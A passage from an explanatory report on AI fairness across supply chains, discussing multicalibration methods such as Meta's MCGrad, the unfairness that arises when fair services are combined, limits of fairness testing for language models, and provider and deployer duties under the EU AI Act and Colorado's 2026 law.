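Multicalibration can also reduce accuracy in practice, despite the theory, because the algorithm needs records that the model hasn't already learned from. On the mortgage data, a neural network was fairest to its worst-served group when the researchers held back 40% of the training records for corrections. It was most accurate when they held back only 10%, and the fairer setting was about 2% less accurate.

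*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer algorithm from Meta that has had better results. It needs only a list of attributes, such as age and country, and finds the badly served groups itself. It repeatedly trains small decision trees that take the current score as an extra input, and it stops when accuracy on held-back data no longer improves. On 11 datasets, it reduced multicalibration error across a very large set of groups by 56% on average, compared with 1.4% for the original algorithm. For a short list of groups chosen in advance, it reduced the error by 54% and the original algorithm reduced it by 36%.

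These results conflict with those of Hansen and colleagues less than they seem to. Some of Meta's datasets had more than three million records, while Hansen and colleagues' tables had at most about 200,000. Tax and colleagues also measured the strength of the statistical evidence that a group's scores were wrong. With millions of records, even a tiny error can produce strong evidence, so a 56% reduction in this measure may make little difference to anyone in the group.

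Meta has used MCGrad on hundreds of live models. In 24 of 27 live comparisons, it significantly outperformed an older way of adjusting the scores. In a separate evaluation of 120 models, it improved overall calibration for 86% of them. All the published figures for these live models are overall averages, so they show that the method is useful to Meta but not which groups of users benefited.

Some of the 120 models got worse. The researchers examined a sample of these and found that engineers had often made mistakes in preparing the data, and in some cases had trained and tested a model on clearly different populations. Such a mismatch is a mistake within one company, but a provider that sells to many customers faces it all the time.

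In September 2026, Globus-Harris and Livni Navon were still asking whether multicalibration is worth the training data it uses. They provide the first general theory for methods like Meta's, including a guarantee for the worst-served group on the list. They also show that such methods still need large amounts of data. A provider with plenty of records and a poorly calibrated model has good reason to try multicalibration. Other providers should first check whether a simple adjustment of the whole scale works as well.

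### Fair parts can make an unfair system

Customers often combine services, and a combination of fair services isn't necessarily fair. Cynthia Dwork and Christina Ilvento examined this problem in *Fairness Under Composition* (2018), including the case of advertisers that compete for the same space. Suppose an employer wants to show a job advertisement to every qualified person, with or without children, but a grocery delivery company outbids it for 80% of new parents and 20% of other people. Each company has a sensible policy for its own product, yet new parents see the job advertisement 20% of the time and everyone else sees it 80% of the time.

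The same thing can happen when a customer uses two services in a row. For example, an employer might buy a video-interview service and a skills test from different providers, and invite only people who pass both. Suppose each service passes half of group A and half of group B. In group A, the same people pass both, so 50% are invited. In group B, the two results are unrelated, so only 25% are invited. Both providers can truthfully report equal selection rates, but the employer's process would fail the four-fifths rule because group B's selection rate is only half of group A's.

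Neither provider could have found this alone, because it depends on how the two sets of results overlap. Multicalibrating each score separately wouldn't prevent it. To find it, the employer would have to test the combined process, or the two providers would have to share their results for the same applicants.

### Language models without a right answer

Multicalibration needs a score and an outcome to check it against, and some uses of language models provide both. For example, if a model gives a confidence level with each answer to a factual question, a tester can check whether answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time for each topic or group of users. Detommaso and colleagues (2024) used multicalibration to improve language models' confidence estimates.

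Most chatbot replies have no such outcome, because there is no correct reference letter or bedtime story to compare them with. A tester could ask people to rate the replies and treat the ratings as outcomes, but the result would depend on the raters, as it did when strangers rated tweets in African American English.

In *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, Anthis and colleagues conclude that no general-purpose language model can be fair in the sense that technical definitions require. They consider the main definitions in turn:

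- A model can't treat people equally by not knowing their group, because names, dialect and life stories run through ordinary text.
- Measures that compare groups need a fixed population and task. A general-purpose model has countless combinations of users, tasks and characteristics, and a fix for one may harm another.
- Some fairness rules for search engines share out attention among the websites in the results. A chatbot that answers the question itself may send readers to none of them.
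- Making each part of a system fair does not help enough, for the reasons Dwork and Ilvento gave.

This impossibility differs from the one Kleinberg and colleagues proved, which is algebraic and can't be overcome with effort. The second item in the list is largely a problem of scale, which effort can reduce. Testing 1,000 tasks on 4,000 combinations of characteristics, with 100 replies for each pairing, would take 400 million replies. That would be expensive, but a company that serves hundreds of millions of people could afford it. Deciding what a fair reply would be for each task is harder, and more computing power doesn't settle that.

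The argument rules out certifying a language model as fair for every use, but it is still possible to show that a model is fair enough for one use, such as sorting rental enquiries at a particular company. Anthis and colleagues themselves recommend testing models in context and working out what developers are responsible for.

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, put the blame elsewhere. They argue that unfairness in generative models persists mainly because researchers test it in ways that nobody can compare. To illustrate this, they had one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four jobs. They used four types of prompt and counted how often the text contained words from a list of stereotypes. These are the rates for whichever of the four groups had the most:

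| Type of prompt | Texts with stereotype words |
|---|---|
| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% |
| Write a human resources memo | 4% |

An auditor who flagged any rate above 5% would fail the model on stories and pass it on memos. The result also varied by chance, from 9.4% to 12.5%, when the researchers repeated the test with the same prompts.

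They go too far in concluding that the auditor's choice of prompt decides the verdict and the model does not, because the model did use more stereotype words in stories than in memos. The OpenAI models that Eloundou and colleagues tested likewise showed the most bias in open-ended writing. A customer that builds a storytelling app needs the result for stories. The rate in stories was high for all four groups, and the average differences between groups were small, so this test is better evidence of stereotypes in general than of unequal treatment.

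Vladimirova and colleagues propose a "Fairness Card", a standard report that would accompany a model or any claim to have made one fairer. It would record the prompts, the groups compared, the scoring method, and whether the testers counted refusals. Refusals matter because a model can appear less biased simply by declining more questions from some groups. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that a company could still choose flattering prompts, and that a card can go out of date when a provider changes its model without notice, as Jigsaw did with Perspective. They also write that cards don't directly solve allocative harms such as lost jobs or loans.

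One reply to Anthis and colleagues is that if fairness depends on context, customers have even more need of comparable reports about how a model behaves in each context. The two positions are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest, because a customer that can't get a general guarantee has to rely on evidence from uses like its own.

The stronger claim, that poor evaluation is the main reason for unfairness, fits some services better than others. Companies reduced their gender-labelling errors soon after auditors measured them, but Meta's DINOv3 image model still does much worse on objects in poor homes, even though Meta measures this itself.

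## The EU AI Act and the duty to check that a service suits its setting

EU law divides the work of producing evidence that a service is fair in a particular use between the companies in the supply chain. *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), usually called the AI Act, has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores people's credit or helps decide who gets public benefits.

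### A CV scorer made in Dublin and used in Portugal

Suppose a recruitment firm in Dublin rents a general-purpose language model through an API. It adds its own prompts and software to make a tool that scores CVs, then sells the tool under its own name to a supermarket chain in Portugal. The Act calls a company a provider if it develops a model or system and markets it under its own name, so the model's developer and the recruitment firm are both providers. The supermarket chain is the deployer.

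| Company | Role | Main duties | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give the recruitment firm documentation (Article 53) | 2 August 2025 |
| Recruitment firm | Provider of a high-risk system | Use suitable data, look for bias, write instructions (Articles 10 and 13) | 2 December 2027 |
| Supermarket | Deployer | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor the tool, tell applicants about it (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |

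The recruitment firm has the most to do, although it did not train the model.

A customer can also become a provider. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces the current wording of Article 25, under which the supermarket would take over the provider's duties if it put its own brand on the CV scorer or substantially modified it. A company also takes on these duties if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that the system becomes high-risk.

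This last rule could surprise many employers. If a manager at the supermarket tells an office chatbot to score CVs, the supermarket has arguably turned a general system into a high-risk one. The supermarket would then need technical documentation, a quality management system and an entry in an EU database. Lawyers could dispute whether writing a prompt is enough to change a system's purpose. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle this.

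Moving a high-risk tool to a new setting has milder consequences. Suppose the Dublin firm sold its scorer for office jobs in Ireland, and the supermarket used it unchanged to choose warehouse staff in Portugal. The supermarket would break its duty to follow the tool's instructions, but it probably wouldn't become a provider, because the tool was already high-risk and nobody had modified it.

### Who has to check the fit

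Under Article 10, the recruitment firm's data must take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which it intends customers to use the tool. The data must also represent the people concerned well enough, and the firm must look for biases likely to cause illegal discrimination. If the firm declares that the tool is for office jobs in Ireland, it needs data that suit applicants for those jobs. If it also wants to sell the tool for warehouse jobs in Portugal, it needs data that suit those applicants too. The rule sensibly requires a firm that claims more uses to do more testing. But no outside body inspects a hiring tool before it goes on sale, so the firm judges its own compliance.

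Article 10 is hard to apply to a rented model, because the firm can't inspect the data the model company used to train it. For systems developed without training a model, the rules cover only the test data. The firm could argue that it trained nothing, so it is responsible only for its test data. A regulator could reply that the tool depends on a trained model. The firm's reading is more practical, because the firm can comply with it.

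Article 13 requires the tool's instructions to state its accuracy, its known risks and, "when appropriate", its performance for particular groups. That phrase gives the firm wide discretion. It could report results for men and women but not for age groups, although age bias was the most consistent bias in the tests of ten hiring models described earlier. The Act also sets no numerical limit like the American four-fifths rule.

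The supermarket must assign oversight of the tool to trained people with authority to act. It must also keep the tool's logs for at least six months, tell applicants that it uses the tool, and report serious problems. If it controls the input data, it must make sure the data are relevant and representative. But Article 26 does not require it to test the tool on its own applicants first, as Mass General Brigham did with the sepsis model on its own patients. Monitoring is a weak substitute, because a manager learns only how the people she hired perform and so can't identify good applicants whom the tool rejected.

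Article 27 comes closer to a check on context. Before using a high-risk system, some deployers must write down which groups it is likely to affect, how it could harm them and how they could complain. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess credit or to price life and health insurance. It would cover a city council that bought the CV scorer, and probably an EU border authority that bought age-estimation software like Britain's, but not the supermarket. The council would only have to describe the risks, not measure error rates.

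### What applies now

Most of these duties are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 10, 13, 25, 26 and 27 were due to apply to hiring tools from August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for high-risk AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028. The supermarket must still obey ordinary discrimination law in the meantime.

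Older tools may stay exempt for much longer. If the Dublin firm sells its first copy before December 2027, the high-risk rules will not apply to that design until the firm changes it significantly, and the firm can keep selling identical copies to new customers. This gives the firm a reason not to fix a biased design, since a thorough repair could trigger all the duties at once. A tool built on a language model may not stay exempt for long, because the firm will probably want to switch to a newer model, and a regulator could well call that a significant change. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

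Article 53 already applies, though companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Article 4a, a new amendment that makes bias checks easier, also applies already. Companies need information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to compare results for those groups, but EU data protection law tightly restricts its use. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use this information to find and correct bias. Article 4a extends the permission to deployers and to other AI systems, but does not require any of them to check for bias.

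To use this information, the company must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must delete the information once it has corrected the bias, and may not pass it to anyone else. The supermarket therefore couldn't send its applicants' ethnicity records to the recruitment firm for a check across all the firm's customers. Each customer could still count its own results and share anonymous totals, which would help with groups too small for one employer to assess alone.

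### Whether the firms in the middle can do their part

When the Act was still a draft, Lewicki and colleagues objected that its division of responsibility ignored how AI services work. One provider has many customers, each with its own risks. Those customers are often small and lack the information, skills and bargaining power to correct a system they don't control.

The final Act partly addresses the complaint about information. Under Article 53, the model company must tell the recruitment firm enough to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet its own duties. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its size and design, its acceptable use policy, and where its training data came from. Error rates for different groups are not on the list. The model company records its methods for detecting bias in a longer file that it keeps for the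 authorities. The firm can argue that it needs results by group to comply, but no provision expressly entitles it to them.

The firm and the model company must also sign a written agreement on the information, technical access and other help that the firm needs. The 2026 amendment mentions AI models by name in this rule and introduces fines for breaking it, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now supply technical documentation, disclose known failures and give access for testing. This is close to the information that Lewicki and colleagues thought customers lacked.

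However, a provider can avoid this last duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. If the office chatbot came with such a notice, the supermarket would still have become a provider when its manager used the chatbot to score CVs, but the chatbot's maker would not have to help the supermarket. Providers can also cite trade secrets.

The objection about control still applies. If the recruitment firm's prompt brought out a racial bias, as company descriptions did in the hiring tests, the firm could reword the prompt. But it couldn't edit the inside of the model, which was the repair that worked best in those tests. Neither Article 25 nor Article 53 requires the model company to make that repair or to keep offering the version the firm tested.

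A firm that builds on an open-weight model could make the edit itself. But the makers of most free, open-source models are exempt from the duty to inform under Article 53, so this firm may have a weaker right to information than firms with less control over their models.

The Act does give the recruitment firm some leverage, because the firm can't lawfully sell a new tool that breaks the rules from December 2027. It will have to find a supplier that helps it comply, and AI model companies may compete for such customers. That competition would do more for a large recruitment company than for one with six employees. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary standard contract terms, which would help small firms.

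### What a card can tell a customer

A standard document could save each customer from negotiating for the same facts. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards*, short documents in which developers state what a model is for, which uses are out of scope, and how well it works for different groups and combinations of groups. IBM researchers proposed *FactSheets*, which describe a whole service, since one service may combine several models. They modeled these on manufacturers' declarations that a product meets a standard. Amazon began publishing *AI Service Cards* in 2022 for services such as face matching and speech transcription.

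Cards work best for narrow services. A face-matching service does one job, so its error rates for different groups are useful to most customers if their photographs resemble those in the test. With a general language model, which does thousands of jobs, a result for one job may mean little for another.

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 illustrates the difficulty. If the Dublin firm built its scorer on this model, it would want to know whether the model gives older applicants lower marks, or treats Portuguese names differently from Irish ones. The card's name test, described earlier, covers only how the model treats male and female users, so the firm couldn't use it to answer either question. The firm would learn more by running matched CVs through its own prompts.

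A card is also limited to the tests that somebody ran. In *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who work on AI software, with projects in 23 countries. They found that teams often put model performance, deadlines and missing features ahead of fairness, and that they documented fairness inconsistently. Twenty-six interviews can't show how common this is, but a mandatory form would not by itself give such a team time to test.

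### What companies tell their investors

Disclosures under American securities law give some idea of what companies reveal when they have to. Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission must describe their main risks in public reports, and investors can sue over misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with AI incidents recorded in public databases. For 1,901 of the incidents, reports were available from both before and after the event.

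They sorted harms into 24 types, such as discrimination or security weaknesses. They counted a company as having disclosed a risk if the "risk factors" section of its annual or quarterly reports mentioned the same type of AI risk as the incident. For disclosure after the incident, reporting the incident itself also counted.

| Number of incidents | Disclosed before | Not disclosed before |
|---|---|---|
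| Disclosed afterwards | 845 | 99 |
| Not disclosed afterwards | 7 | 950 |

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type of risk that the company did not mention before or after. The figure depends on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a mention of any AI harm counts.

This test was generous, because a sentence warning that "our AI may produce biased results" would count as a match for any discrimination incident, whichever product caused it and whomever it hurt. Almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole, from which an employer choosing a CV scorer would learn almost nothing.

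Companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society at large. One incident they missed was a change to Google's search algorithms that cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. Some discrimination incidents did match a disclosed risk. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that this is because people who suffer discrimination can hold a company to account, which makes their problem a risk for investors.

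The study covers documents written for investors, so it doesn't show that model cards have the same gaps. It does suggest that companies rarely volunteer bad news, since they reported fewer than 2% of the incidents themselves. The AI Act will not do much to inform other customers, because it requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. The supermarket might never hear that the same scorer had failed at another chain.

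### Colorado's narrower law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). It is due to start on 1 January 2027, although Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

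The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans, education and similar matters. Developers must tell deployers about its intended uses, categories of training data and known limitations. Unlike the EU, Colorado does not require data suited to the setting, and its list of documents doesn't mention performance for particular groups.

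It is more specific about what happens later. A company that sells a CV scorer must notify employers of any update likely to change its results materially. Users of Perspective could not count on such a warning. An employer that rejects an applicant with the scorer's help has 30 days to explain what part the scorer played. The applicant can then ask for a review by a trained person who can overturn the decision, though the employer must offer this only where it is "commercially reasonable".

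If an applicant sues under Colorado's discrimination laws, the court divides the fault between developer and deployer. Neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its share to the other. The developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised or agreed to, which partly answers, for Colorado, the question raised in *Mobley v. Workday*. These liability rules may protect applicants better than the paperwork does, because they give both companies a financial reason to test the tool.

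### Letting providers forbid untested uses

A provider could also forbid customers to use its service in ways it hasn't tested. Both laws encourage this. The EU exempts providers that rule out high-risk uses, and Colorado exempts a general chatbot if its terms forbid such decisions and nobody markets, configures or intends it for them.

The case for restrictions is strongest when customers can't judge the risk themselves. A supermarket manager with a chatbot, for example, doesn't know which tests the model company has run. A ban can also prevent harm before anyone has proof of it, whereas an audit detects harm afterwards. The people most at risk, such as job applicants, have no say in which tool the employer uses.

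But an unenforced ban can make things worse. Suppose a model company forbids its 10,000 business customers to use its chatbot for hiring, and 200 do so anyway. Their applicants face the same untested model as they would without the ban, but under the EU exemption the company no longer has to give those 200 employers documentation or access for testing.

Strict bans would also hurt some of the groups that providers have neglected. If a company had tested its speech service only on American accents, a ban on untested uses would shut out Ugandan speakers, some of whom may prefer a poor service to none. A provider might forbid hiring uses to protect its own hiring product. An employer that loses access to a language model may go back to relying on a hurried manager who is no fairer.

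The choice between a warning and a ban should therefore depend on who a mistake would harm. A user who can see that a transcript is wrong and stop using the service needs a clear warning more than a ban. For decisions about jobs, homes or asylum, a ban until someone has tested the use is easier to defend, as long as customers can run silent trials like those in hospitals. Without such trials, nobody could collect the evidence needed to lift the ban.

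Enforcement also raises a privacy problem. A model company could probably spot an account that sends it thousands of CVs, but only by examining requests full of applicants' personal details. It could limit the intrusion by looking for obvious patterns and asking the customer about them, but at present it has little legal reason to ask. In Colorado, a developer that learns of a use outside its terms does not have to document that use just because it knows about it. Legislators could make the exemptions conditional, so that a provider that knows about a use its terms forbid has to stop it or supply the documentation.
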